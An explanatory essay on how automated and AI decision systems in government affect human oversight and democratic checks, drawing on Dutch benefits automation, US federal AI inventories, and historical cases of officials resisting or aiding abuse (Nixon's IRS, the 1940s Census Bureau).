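# Human oversight and democratic control of decisions made at machine speed

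## How decisions moved from officials to automated systems

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or event, or produces the score or recommendation the decision is based on. Tax offices, benefits agencies, police forces, banks and employers use them. Some are a few lines of arithmetic copied from a statute, and others are large AI models. They can run at machine speed, which means they make decisions too quickly or in too great a volume for a person to consider each one before it takes effect. Democratic control of administration developed around officials who worked through files by hand, superiors who countersigned their decisions, and courts that heard complaints. Scholars of law and public administration have argued for more than twenty years about how much of that control survives when software makes most of the decisions.

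### One claim from start to finish

A hypothetical benefits agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, or about 4,000 per working day. If 2% of them are wrong, it makes 20,000 wrong decisions a year, or about 80 per working day. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates of any real office.

Suppose a warehouse worker who has lost half her shifts asks this agency for an income supplement. The agency starts with data from her form, her employer's wage records and the population register, which shows who lives with her. It then applies a rule or a score. A rule sets out what happens if a condition is met, such as paying the difference if weekly income falls below the limit. A score is an estimate, usually made by a statistical model from past cases. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a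 child welfare model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect.

Someone has to set a threshold before a score can determine what happens to a claim. The invented agency might send every claim with a fraud score of 15 or more to an investigator and pay the rest. Lowering the threshold to 14 would also send every claim that scores 14 to an investigator, and the agency could make that change without opening a single file. Once the threshold has been applied, the agency pays, refuses or holds the claim and sends the woman a notice explaining what happened and why. She can appeal if she disagrees. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses the term "score-to-action layer" for the cut-offs, rules for exceptions, required reasons and records that connect a score to an action. An AI model outputs only a probability,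 and according to Peterson, an office bound by law cannot use it until someone has built this layer.

Where a person acts along the way depends on who does the deciding.

| Stage | When caseworkers decide | When software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An official reads the form and may telephone with questions | Databases fill in the form and the claimant checks it |
| Rule or score | An official interprets the rule for this claimant | The code applies one interpretation, which its designers chose |
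| Threshold | An official judges what looks suspicious | Managers or analysts set one cut-off for everybody |
| Action | An official decides, sometimes with a superior's signature | The system pays, refuses or refers the claim to a person |
| Notice | An official writes or explains | The system sends a standard letter, or nothing |
| Appeal | Someone reviews the first official's judgment | An official looks at the case, often for the first time |

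The right-hand column describes offices that already existed a decade ago. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) traces Dutch child benefit from a child's birth to the payment. The municipality registers the birth and passes the details to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computer prepares an application for the parents to check. In a standard case, the parents do nothing else. The computer decided 77% of applications in 2014. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case crossed a border and the database lacked the facts. The amount changes when the child turns 6 and again at 12, but the parents receive no decision unless they ask for one. The Bank's decision also triggers another agency's computers to start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement.

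A mistake in the first register can therefore pass through three organisations before anyone has a reason to check it, and removing it is then difficult. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff sometimes could not delete a code they had withdrawn and could only add a note saying it was wrong.

### From the street to the screen to the system

The best-known account of how agencies came to work this way predates current AI systems. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's concept of "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have considerable discretion to decide whether and how a rule applies. The paper describes how this discretion disappeared at two Dutch agencies, one of which awarded student grants.

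At first, student grants officers knew their students. They phoned them to ask how they were doing, and sometimes phoned the dean as well. They also gave women less than men because they assumed women could sew their own clothes, and one head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print letters. But automating one step of a process requires staff to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s an officer could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law specified the assessment in such detail that the agency replaced its officers with form processors. They entered the data, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy.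 From about 1996 students began entering their own data, and the agency started to phase out the form processors too. What remains is a system-level bureaucracy, made up of designers and lawyers who maintain the software, managers who monitor production, and a help desk and an objections department that deal with the public.

In a system-level bureaucracy, discretion moves from officers to the system's designers. They decide what counts as income, how to interpret a vague word in the statute and which database to rely on, and they decide it once for everyone, without meeting a student. The grants agency's designers coded their own interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which the administrative court rejected. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that such work amounts to a form of legislation and that parliament should be able to check it. That may be difficult, because in the child benefit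 and tax systems of the later study, even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from decades of accumulated code.

Automation also had benefits. An officer at the window could look outside to see who had come by car, and software does not use such observations. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them. In a footnote they add that most errors in that research arose where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily, so a partly automated office may be worse than a manual or fully automated one. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from two "decision-making factories" that apply detailed if/then law to thousands of similar cases, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

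### What AI agents change

While a scoring tool answers one question about one case, an AI agent pursues a goal through a chain of steps, using other software as it goes. To process the warehouse worker's claim, an agent might fetch her wage record, find a missing month, write to the employer, interpret the reply, recalculate the supplement, suspend the old payment and draft the letter. Each step builds on the one before, so by the time an official approves the letter, the earlier steps have largely settled the result. Santoro (2026) makes this complaint in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, arguing that the human reviewer often becomes involved only at the end of the chain.

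In the view of Rystrøm and colleagues, governance then has to cover the whole process rather than single decisions, and monitoring the system while it runs replaces checking results afterwards. Public bodies are poorly set up for that. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials and found that data-protection and security staff step in when prompted by something like a new project or a new kind of data, and are seldom involved after giving approval. Six people from one training course cannot represent governments in general, though anyone who has taken an IT project through a compliance office will probably recognise the pattern. It is hard to say how much agents already do. In June 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues described agents in government as still in their infancy, while PYMNTS's *AI Agents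 Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026), a trade-press piece from October, describes them as taking on permits, benefits claims and document validation.

### Three things people call speed

Complaints that automated government is "too fast" run together three different properties.

Automation shortens the time a single decision takes, and with it the time anyone has to intervene before the decision takes effect. A caseworker might need twenty minutes to decide a warehouse worker's benefits claim, while a program needs a fraction of a second. The benefits agency could easily hold each result overnight to allow time for intervention, but a system that steers traffic can't wait that long.

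Volume is a separate problem from speed. If a caseworker needs twenty minutes per claim, an eight-hour day holds 24 claims, and the invented agency needs about 167 people doing nothing else to read all 4,000 in a day. Slowing the program down would not reduce that number. Real volumes run much higher. Zouridis and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority's computer decides about 90% of 11 million returns a year. Citizens' own AI tools are now increasing volumes further. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, including German social courts that attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. That attribution is the courts' own estimate, but an increase is unsurprising when a complaint takes almost no effort to write.

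Automated systems also make many identical decisions at once. When 167 caseworkers make 80 mistakes in a day, the mistakes differ. One caseworker misreads a payslip, and another forgets an exception for carers. A program that misreads one kind of payslip misreads every payslip of that kind on the same night. Even if the caseworkers and the program both have an error rate of 2%, the program can wrong thousands of people in the same way before anyone connects the cases, as benefits systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan did.

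A delay gives officials time to review a single decision, and more staff can review more decisions. Neither helps much when many decisions are made at once, because each reviewer sees only one file, which may look normal on its own.

### In, on and over the loop

The usual answer to all three is to keep a person involved, which can mean quite different arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The Dutch grants officers of the early 1980s were in the loop, since no grant went out until one of them had accepted it, but according to Bovens and Zouridis they "merely pressed a button". A required approval can therefore fall well short of meaningful human control, for which the person needs enough information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome.

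With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Santoro mentions the software in Los Angeles and New York that continually adjusts traffic signals. An engineer who monitors such a network and can override it when a bad pattern develops is on the loop, even though no one approves each signal change.

With a human over the loop, people set the system's goals and limits and review its overall results, but don't intervene in individual decisions. Dutch speeding fines have worked roughly like this since a reform in 1990. Before the reform, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computer sent the fine without human intervention. People still wrote the table of fines and decided where to put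 the cameras. Nobody looked at a case unless the driver appealed, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

AI agents push offices towards this last arrangement. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) deduces from a model that an executive may end up approving a policy for a whole class of actions, and that as the time to intervene shrinks, the limits on those actions and the means of reversing them may have to be in place before the system starts. Staffing cuts push offices the same way. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

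### How much of government works this way

The United States publishes the most quoted figure. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the federal inventory of AI uses listed 3,611 entries in April 2026, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. The total is not a count of machines making decisions about Americans.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for the federal AI inventory. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its work. Agencies must list projects in use, projects still in development and projects they dropped during the past year. They may report common office tools in bulk, such as software that drafts documents or sorts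 email. The inventory excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, and most basic and applied research. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that it also leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Because the inventory covers only federal agencies, it does not count states' use of AI to process unemployment claims and permits, which PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes.

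Growth figures need the same care. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a one-year rise of 105% and Brookings gives 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024. Part of the rise in both figures comes from changes in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* cites a NASA spokeswoman who said that the reporting had changed and actual use had not changed much.

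Agencies marked 445 entries, about 12%, as "high-impact", a label that obliges them to test the system and manage its risks. The label applies only where the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. The 2024 rules were broader and covered systems that controlled or "significantly influenced" the outcome. A fraud score that an official glances at and follows might or might not qualify under the new test, and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that the difference "can be really hard to tell". Agencies have used this latitude to decide that 110 uses the rules presume to be high-impact were not. In August 2026 the federal personnel office said AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*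 (2026). Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about risk.

Even a complete inventory would reveal little about decisions made at machine speed. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Schneier on Security, 2026) counts 70 translation tools among the entries, and a translation tool need not decide anything. Ordinary rule-based software, like that used for Dutch child benefits, can settle millions of claims, but scholars disagree on whether it counts as AI. The Social Security Administration has 17 entries that support service delivery and benefits processing. Each might affect anywhere from a few dozen to several million cases a year, but OMB's reporting form has no field for the number of decisions.

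## How slow institutions restrain abuse of power, and what slowness costs

If the invented benefits agency went back to deciding claims by hand, an order from the top would reach a claimant only if its 167 caseworkers carried it out. In 1952 President Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would discover this when he gave orders from the Oval Office and nothing happened. Rozenshtein (2025) retells the story in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on presidential power, and worries that AI will make such orders effective.

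Bureaucratic friction is the delay, cost, disagreement and need for cooperation that an order meets on its way through a human institution. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, sees protection in this friction, which reformers usually count as waste. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that a liberal democracy should not want officials to be agents who faithfully do whatever their principal wants, though that is the standard view of their role. He thinks even an elected government should have to get past officials who object, judges who block its orders and administrators who demand a justification, because some of what elected governments want is hasty or tyrannical.

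He distinguishes two effects software can have on such institutions. In an "algocracy", algorithms support an administration that people still run. In an "algoarchy", algorithms have replaced the places where officials could argue with each other and resist. The number of staff doesn't show which of the two a country has, because a large staff of isolated clerks clicking "approve" provides only formal human control.

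The argument that friction restrains abuse of power is hard to test in this general form, because "friction" covers both an official refusing an illegal order and a letter taking eleven weeks to arrive. But the argument can be divided into five mechanisms, each of which automation weakens in a different way.

### Officials refuse or stall

Suppose a new minister tells the agency to hold up claims from a town that votes for the opposition. If caseworkers decide the claims, the minister needs their help with every file. Some will refuse, and others will ask for the instruction in writing, misplace it, or read it so narrowly that nothing changes. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by several legal scholars, explains why American officials resist in these ways. Employment rules protect them when they refuse to break the law, a later president's prosecutors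 may charge them if they comply, and they have their own moral and political commitments. None of these reasons applies to software, so if software decides the claims, the minister needs only one analyst willing to add a postcode to the fraud score.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, describe the size and continuity of the civil service as ballast. A new president's orders have little effect until public servants change what they do. Swapping one AI model for another, or editing its instructions, is much easier than replacing tens of thousands of people. Schneier and Sanders grant that this ease could also help a new government quickly deliver what its voters asked for.

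Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. Armies and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. A leader whose forces were automated would not need to win soldiers' support.

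Writing for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure to make government AI systems follow the law, and they do not assume that these systems will obey leaders by default. They ask what might weaken that pressure. A head of state can use real authority to insist that a system put presidential commands first. Somebody must also decide what prevails when the law, an instruction and ordinary ethics conflict, and in a war nobody may take the time to do so. Most of this concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts and can control robots, so it applies to a future army. The argument about civil servants requires much less capable AI, as the example of the analyst with the postcode suggests.

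### Officials leak

An official who won't confront a minister can still tell a journalist about abuse. According to Lawfare, the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed all became public because insiders talked. Leaking punishes abuse after it happens, and the fear of leaks deters some abuse. AI systems in government will have to protect government secrets, so by default they won't expose scandals. This gives officials with something to hide a reason to assign the work to AI instead of people.

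The more people know of the minister's order, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 167 caseworkers know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁷, or about 81%. If only three people know, say the minister, an aide and the analyst, the chance is about 3%.

The independence assumption overstates how likely a large office is to expose abuse, because fear spreads among staff as easily as courage. It also understates what a small office could expose. The people who remain in an automated agency may have access to far more information than any caseworker had, and Snowden alone had a great many files. Automation reduces the number of witnesses but probably increases how much each could disclose.

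### Too few staff to pursue everyone

Enforcement discretion is officials' freedom to choose which violations to pursue. Rozenshtein argues that much of American liberty rests on it. The country has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, and prosecutors and agencies choose their cases partly because they cannot pursue every violation. This discretion lets them show mercy and consider context. In *Heckler v. Chaney* and similar cases, the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review decisions not to enforce the law, because agencies have to ration scarce resources.

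Rozenshtein examines the legal consequences of ending the shortage of enforcement capacity with machines that can detect every violation and draft every penalty notice. The US Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. A president who directed the immigration service to find every visa overstay and act on each one could defend the order as merely thorough. The president might even claim to have no choice, since Congress wrote the statutes and nothing now prevents their full enforcement.

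Penalties would then fall more heavily than legislators intended. Imagine that 30,000 of the benefits agency's claimants break some rule each year, mostly by reporting a change of hours late, and that its investigators can handle 1,000 cases. The legislature has set the penalty at $3,000, expecting investigators to pursue organised fraud and ignore late forms. The investigators impose $3 million in penalties a year. Software that pursued all 30,000 cases would, without any new vote in the legislature, impose $90 million, most of it on people who were late with a form.

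One objection is that human discretion has a poor record. The Dutch grants officers used theirs to pay women less because women could sew. Livermore concedes that in American courts the random assignment of a judge or prosecutor can determine whether a defendant gets years in prison or supervised release. Rozenshtein goes further and allows that automated enforcement might satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection better than officials do, because it would treat identical violations the same way.

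The objection is right about the officer at the window, but it is less persuasive about the person who controls the system, because violations can be detected consistently and still be punished selectively. Forethought points out that governments often hold legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour could let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. If software finds all 30,000 violations, the minister can choose which violators to punish, so discretion remains but fewer people hold it.

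### Colleagues want reasons

Before an American official can do much, other offices have to agree. They meet and write a memo, and if they can't settle the question, it goes up to the next level. At each meeting, someone may ask what the order is for, whether it is legal, or whether anyone knows of a fact that makes it foolish. This blocks mistaken orders as well as wicked ones. Livermore's "institutions" consist largely of such meetings, so he doubts that clerks working alone, each approving a single file, can replace them.

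Rozenshtein describes an AI model that would make the meetings unnecessary. A president today can form real opinions on perhaps 20 or 30 issues, and the rest falls to middle management. In this scenario, the White House would train the model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and have every office clear its decisions with it. The president would then have an "opinion" on wetlands permits and organic food labels without having thought about either. To keep the model from drifting, staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and correct it.

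Jack Goldsmith, also a law professor, was sceptical in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation with Rozenshtein. He asked how a model could have learned what President Trump wanted in the case of a second military strike on a boat off Venezuela, when the president's own preferences were unstable. He doubted that the government was competent to build such a model within three to five years. He also asked what would become of the learning that happens when agencies argue and new facts come up. Rozenshtein replied that whether the executive branch needs deliberation is an empirical question, and that he did not know the answer.

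Rozenshtein's better answer was to claim less. Even an imperfect model would be useful if it followed the president's wishes more closely than a chain of three million employees does, and it would matter most on obscure questions that no political appointee is watching. His example is a model that scores every asylum application, which one president could tune to refuse nearly everybody and the next to admit nearly everybody. This requires no new technology, because the president would be adjusting the same kind of threshold that the benefits agency uses in its fraud score. Rozenshtein is surely right that even a 10% gain in control would be a large change in a presidency that already outweighs Congress.

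### Courts and legislatures need time

An order that takes weeks to carry out can be stopped halfway. Suppose the minister tells the agency to stop payments to 40,000 people, and a caseworker must open each file first. At 4,000 files a day, the work takes ten working days. If a court suspends the order at the end of the third day, 12,000 people have lost their payments and 28,000 have not. Software could finish all 40,000 on the first night, and the court could then only order repayment. Lawfare notes that remedies after the fact are harder to win, especially against the federal government, and may come too late to repair the damage.

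Rozenshtein's most extreme example is an imagined cyberattack at 3:47 a.m. An American defence system detects the probe in 30 milliseconds, selects a counterattack under authority that officials delegated in advance, and disrupts a foreign military's networks within three minutes. A duty officer learns of it at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders from the television news.

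A benefits agency is under no such pressure, so a statute could make its software wait ten days before acting. The delay would give courts back the time to intervene, but it would not bring back the caseworkers who might have refused to carry out a decision or called a journalist.

### Nixon and the tax service

All five mechanisms are hard to observe because an abuse that friction prevented usually leaves no record. Richard Nixon's dealings with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, are an exception, since his aides put their demands in writing and he taped his own conversations.

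A 1952 reorganisation of the IRS was meant to end the widespread political influence that congressional investigators had found there. Afterwards the president appointed only the commissioner, and the chiefs of 58 district offices largely controlled investigations. In April 1970 Nixon's adviser Pat Buchanan complained that the administration had filled none of the agency's 175 senior posts, according to Tax Notes' *Nixon Aide Tried to Weaponize the IRS by Pressuring the Commissioner* (2023). John Dean, the White House counsel, listed what he had been unable to get: tax information on political enemies, audits of selected people, action against foundations that funded left-wing causes, and jobs for Nixon's supporters.

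Randolph Thrower, Nixon's first IRS commissioner, was one obstacle. When the White House wanted its own head of security to run an enforcement branch that would report directly to him, Thrower threatened to resign, and the White House dropped the plan. The House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974), part of the evidence for Nixon's impeachment, records that in January 1971 Thrower tried to see the president to warn him against political influence on the agency. He could not get a meeting and resigned. Nixon had asked for his removal that month.

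Nixon wanted the next IRS commissioner to be someone who would "do what he's told", and he chose Johnnie Walters. On September 11, 1972, Dean gave Walters a list of people to audit, many of them staff or donors of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election. Walters told Dean that acting on it would be "disastrous", Time's *More Evidence* reported. He took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters put the list in a safe, according to Government Executive's *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (1997), and gave it to congressional investigators in 1973. A joint committee of Congress spent six months looking for harassing audits of the 575 people listed and found no evidence of any, according to Feinsilber's *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure*.

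In a memo quoted in Tax Notes, Dean complained that sensitive requests met "resistance, delay and the threat of derogatory exposure". His complaint is a good summary of friction from someone trying to overcome it.

The IRS did not always resist the White House. An assistant commissioner passed it tax information about the preacher Billy Graham, the actor John Wayne and eight other entertainers. Agents also interviewed the Democratic politician Lawrence O'Brien again before the election, after Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman insisted on it. They found nothing damaging, and Ehrlichman still complained to Walters of "foot-dragging tactics". Walters did not report the White House's request to the Justice Department.

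The worst case was the Special Service Staff, a unit at IRS headquarters that reviewed the taxes of political activists from 1969 to 1973, using lists that came partly from the FBI. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a Senate inquiry, counted 8,000 individuals and 3,000 groups among the unit's targets, including the Ford Foundation and fifty branches of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation. The IRS "readily acceded" to this work after Congress and the White House criticised it for neglecting "activist" organisations. The practice predated Nixon. In 1961, the agency had started auditing right-wing groups that President Kennedy had criticised.

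IRS headquarters set up the unit centrally in part because it expected the district offices to resist choosing people for their politics. This arrangement worked for four years, until Walters's successor, Donald Alexander, learned of the unit and abolished it. Another IRS project indexed general intelligence on 465,442 people and groups. It ended in 1975, when it held so much irrelevant material that it no longer served its purpose. The excess material had accidentally limited what the agency could do with the files, and a language model that can read half a million files would remove that limit.

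Nixon's chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, suggested another workaround, in which the White House would pull the tax files of many Republicans as well as Democrats and then not look at the Republicans'. Uniform collection would have disguised the targeting of Democrats, which is a reason to doubt that uniform, automated checks will prevent persecution.

### The census and the internment

In 1942 the US government, with help from the Census Bureau, began removing people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, and it eventually held some 120,000 people in camps. Anderson and Seltzer, a historian and a statistician who used archives to reconstruct the bureau's role, show that the bureau had earlier done the opposite.

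A 1929 law required the Census Bureau to keep individual returns confidential and forbade using them to harm the person concerned. The FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover, complained that the Bureau refused his requests for information about people under investigation, one of whom was Japanese American. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed changing the law. The Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, opposed the change, and they dropped it early in 1940, partly because it would have made people less willing to answer that year's census.

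Austin had to retire in early 1941. Within days of taking over, his successor, J.C. Capt, was working to lift the confidentiality rule. His bill passed the Senate and stalled in the House. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, he asked for an executive order instead but never got one. The budget director then refused to put the repeal into a war powers bill, but Capt had it added in a House committee. It became law in March 1942 as part of the Second War Powers Act.

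The Census Bureau began helping before the law was passed. It started compiling information within days of Pearl Harbor, according to LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*. Capt took the confidentiality rule to cover only individual returns, so his staff produced block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans. The counts named nobody but were precise enough to show the army where to go. On March 21 he telegraphed his chief statistician in the field, telling him not to let "old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices" hamper him.

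In August 1943 the Treasury secretary requested the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry around Washington, and the Census Bureau supplied them in seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The speed suggested to Seltzer that officials were following an established procedure. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The disclosure was legal, and it stayed secret for more than sixty years. During that time the Bureau cited its alleged refusal to give the War Department such names in 1942 as proof that it kept its promises, according to Okamura's *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*.

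### Why one agency refused and the other helped

The law explains part of the difference. Thrower could tell the White House that unauthorised disclosure of tax information was a crime, and Austin could point to the 1929 act. Capt got the act changed. But he had sent out the block counts before then, and the Special Service Staff operated for four years in an agency whose commissioners were refusing other White House demands.

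The character of individual officials explains another part of the restraint, which should worry anyone who credits institutions for it. Nixon appointed three IRS commissioners in a row who refused to do his bidding. At the Census Bureau, replacing one director was enough. Civil servants who had turned Hoover away under Director Austin were serving the purposes of his successor, Capt, within a year. The change of director had roughly the effect that Schneier and Sanders fear from a change of AI model.

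The targets' public standing probably mattered more than these other differences. Walters's list included rich and famous people, among them Paul Newman and Hugh Hefner, whose audits would have made news. The Special Service Staff went after activists, and the Census Bureau exposed a minority that a frightened public had turned against. The IRS protected McGovern's donors but not the Urban League, under the same president and partly under the same commissioner. This suggests that friction works best for people who could have fought back without it.

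The cases also differ in how many people had to cooperate. Ordinary audits of the people on the enemies list would have involved agents in many districts, each with a professional reason to ask why a taxpayer had been chosen. The Special Service Staff picked its targets at headquarters. The Census Bureau already held everyone's answers, and a small staff could tabulate them without visiting any homes. Both abuses relied on central records, a list and few people, as an automated system does, so they are better guides to the benefits agency's future than the case of the commissioner with the safe.

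Two cases are not enough to establish a general rule. Historians know about both because documents survived, and quiet compliance leaves fewer documents than a dispute does. If anything, the record therefore makes friction look more effective than it is. It still supports the limited claim that dispersed officials who can cite a legal duty can stop an order that powerful people would also hate.

### Nobody elected the commissioner

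Goldsmith's democratic objection to Rozenshtein is that the president is elected and the bureaucracy isn't. He asked why central control should be called dictatorship if the law also constrains the AI. Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt also wanted command of their officials, and the Supreme Court has recently stressed that only the president and vice president answer to the whole nation.

Rozenshtein answers by asking readers to imagine the same power in the hands of the politician they most dislike. He adds that a balance between president, Congress and civil service may express the popular will better than one person's preferences do. Goldsmith's "if" is also a large assumption, since nobody has settled how to make an AI system follow the law, or whether Congress could require it. But Rozenshtein admits that the dispute is ultimately about democratic theory.

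The two cases narrow the objection somewhat. Walters refused to do something that Congress, which is also elected, had tried to prevent. Nixon had chosen him, as he had chosen Thrower, Shultz and Alexander, so the resistance that mattered came from political appointees the president could remove. Winning an election gives a president no authority to break the law, so the objection fails against a refusal like Walters's.

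Slowness is much harder to defend when officials stall a lawful policy because they dislike it. Livermore writes approvingly of people who "slow walk decisions they oppose", which would include a caseworker who delays a benefit increase passed by parliament because he thinks claimants are lazy. A defender of friction can reply that delay lets a government reconsider, but that justifies only a few weeks, after which the caseworker is overruling the voters.

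The internment is a harder case for both sides. The president ordered it, Congress backed it and the courts upheld it. An official who refused to hand over the 79 names in 1943 would have had no mandate and, by then, no statute to cite. The refusal would also have been right by the government's own later judgment, since all three branches repudiated the programme in the 1980s. Some people, including Hoover, doubted it even at the time. Anyone who values friction for the abuses it prevents has to accept that preventing some of them would have been illegitimate by the democratic standards of the day.

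### When the delay is the harm

So far, friction has slowed the state when it wants to audit, expel or lock someone up, but most people meet friction when they need something from the state. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan describe three burdens on applicants: learning that a programme exists and whether they qualify, complying with its forms and demands for proof, and bearing the stress and stigma of applying. These burdens fall hardest on people short of money, time or health, who are often the people the programme is for. A warehouse worker who has lost half her shifts may have to miss another to collect a stamped letter from her employer.

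If one extra proof requirement led 5% of the benefits agency's million claimants a year to give up, 50,000 people would go without a decision, two and a half times as many as receive a wrong one. None of them would appear in the error rate. Herd and Moynihan also argue that politicians often create such burdens on purpose, to shrink a programme they don't want to be seen cutting. Friction can therefore serve arbitrary power as well as restrain it, and it is convenient because it keeps people from getting benefits without any official having to sign a refusal.

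Automation can remove much of this. Herd and Moynihan give Social Security pensions as an example of a programme with light burdens, because the government keeps the earnings record and retired workers don't have to prove decades of wages. Dutch child benefit is similar. In *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, Gao says translation software lets people use public services they could not otherwise have understood, and counts language barriers among the frictions that democracy is better without.

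In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley extends this criticism to the rest of government. He disputes the belief, common among American lawyers, that more procedure makes agencies more legitimate and harder for industry to capture. He argues that hearings, comment periods and lawsuits mostly benefit those who can pay for lawyers, and that a government that can't get anything done loses legitimacy for that reason alone. Court challenges can delay a clean-air rule as well as a mass deportation.

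Bagley's argument is a good reason not to defend all friction, but it does not show that a state without any would be safe. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies exist in a narrow corridor between a state too strong for its citizens to control and a state too weak to serve them. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Despite his alarm, Rozenshtein calls himself the farthest thing from an AI sceptic and expects AI to make services faster and less biased.

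A workable way to tell useful delay from harmful delay is to ask what happens to the person while the office does nothing. Delay harms someone who has applied for food money, but it leaves someone the state wants to fine, detain or investigate as they were, and the state bears the burden of waiting. By this test, the benefits agency should let software pay straightforward claims the same night, but should require staff to take time and give reasons before it stops a payment, demands money back or sends a file to investigators. Livermore would object that even fast approval removes the caseworker who can respond to a claimant's circumstances. That is a reason to keep caseworkers for claims the software would refuse, but a weak reason to make everyone wait.

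Some public business does not fit either side of the test. A slow building permit, for example, hurts the builder but may protect the neighbours. Albania has announced that an AI system will choose the winners of all its government contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore finds this easier to defend than most automation, because corruption in Albanian procurement is a recognised problem. But local officials can also use contracts to build alliances that challenge the governing coalition, and a system that ends favouritism may also stop them from doing so.

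A more serious difficulty is that the same records serve both purposes. People answered the 1940 census under a legal promise that nobody would use their answers against them, and within two years officials were using those answers to guide an evacuation. Anderson told Scientific American that there must be a firewall between the agencies that count people and those that investigate them. The benefits agency uses one set of wage records both to pay the warehouse worker and to score her for fraud, so it would have to build that firewall inside its own database.

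## How one fault becomes thousands of wrong decisions

Suppose the invented benefits agency updates its software one night, and the new version misreads payslips from employers who pay every four weeks. The share of wrong decisions rises from 2% to 10%. Nothing crashes, and the letters still go out on time. The number of people harmed depends on how long this lasts:

extra wrong decisions = decisions per day × rise in error rate × days until the fault is found and stopped

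If the fault runs for 80 working days, the agency makes 4,000 × 0.08 × 80 = 25,600 extra wrong decisions, more than the 20,000 it makes in a normal year. Suppose instead that 200 caseworkers decide the claims, each handling 20 a day. The earlier figure of 167 caseworkers didn't allow for holidays and sick days. If one of the 200 misreads the same payslips for 80 working days, that caseworker makes 20 × 0.08 × 80 = 128 extra wrong decisions.

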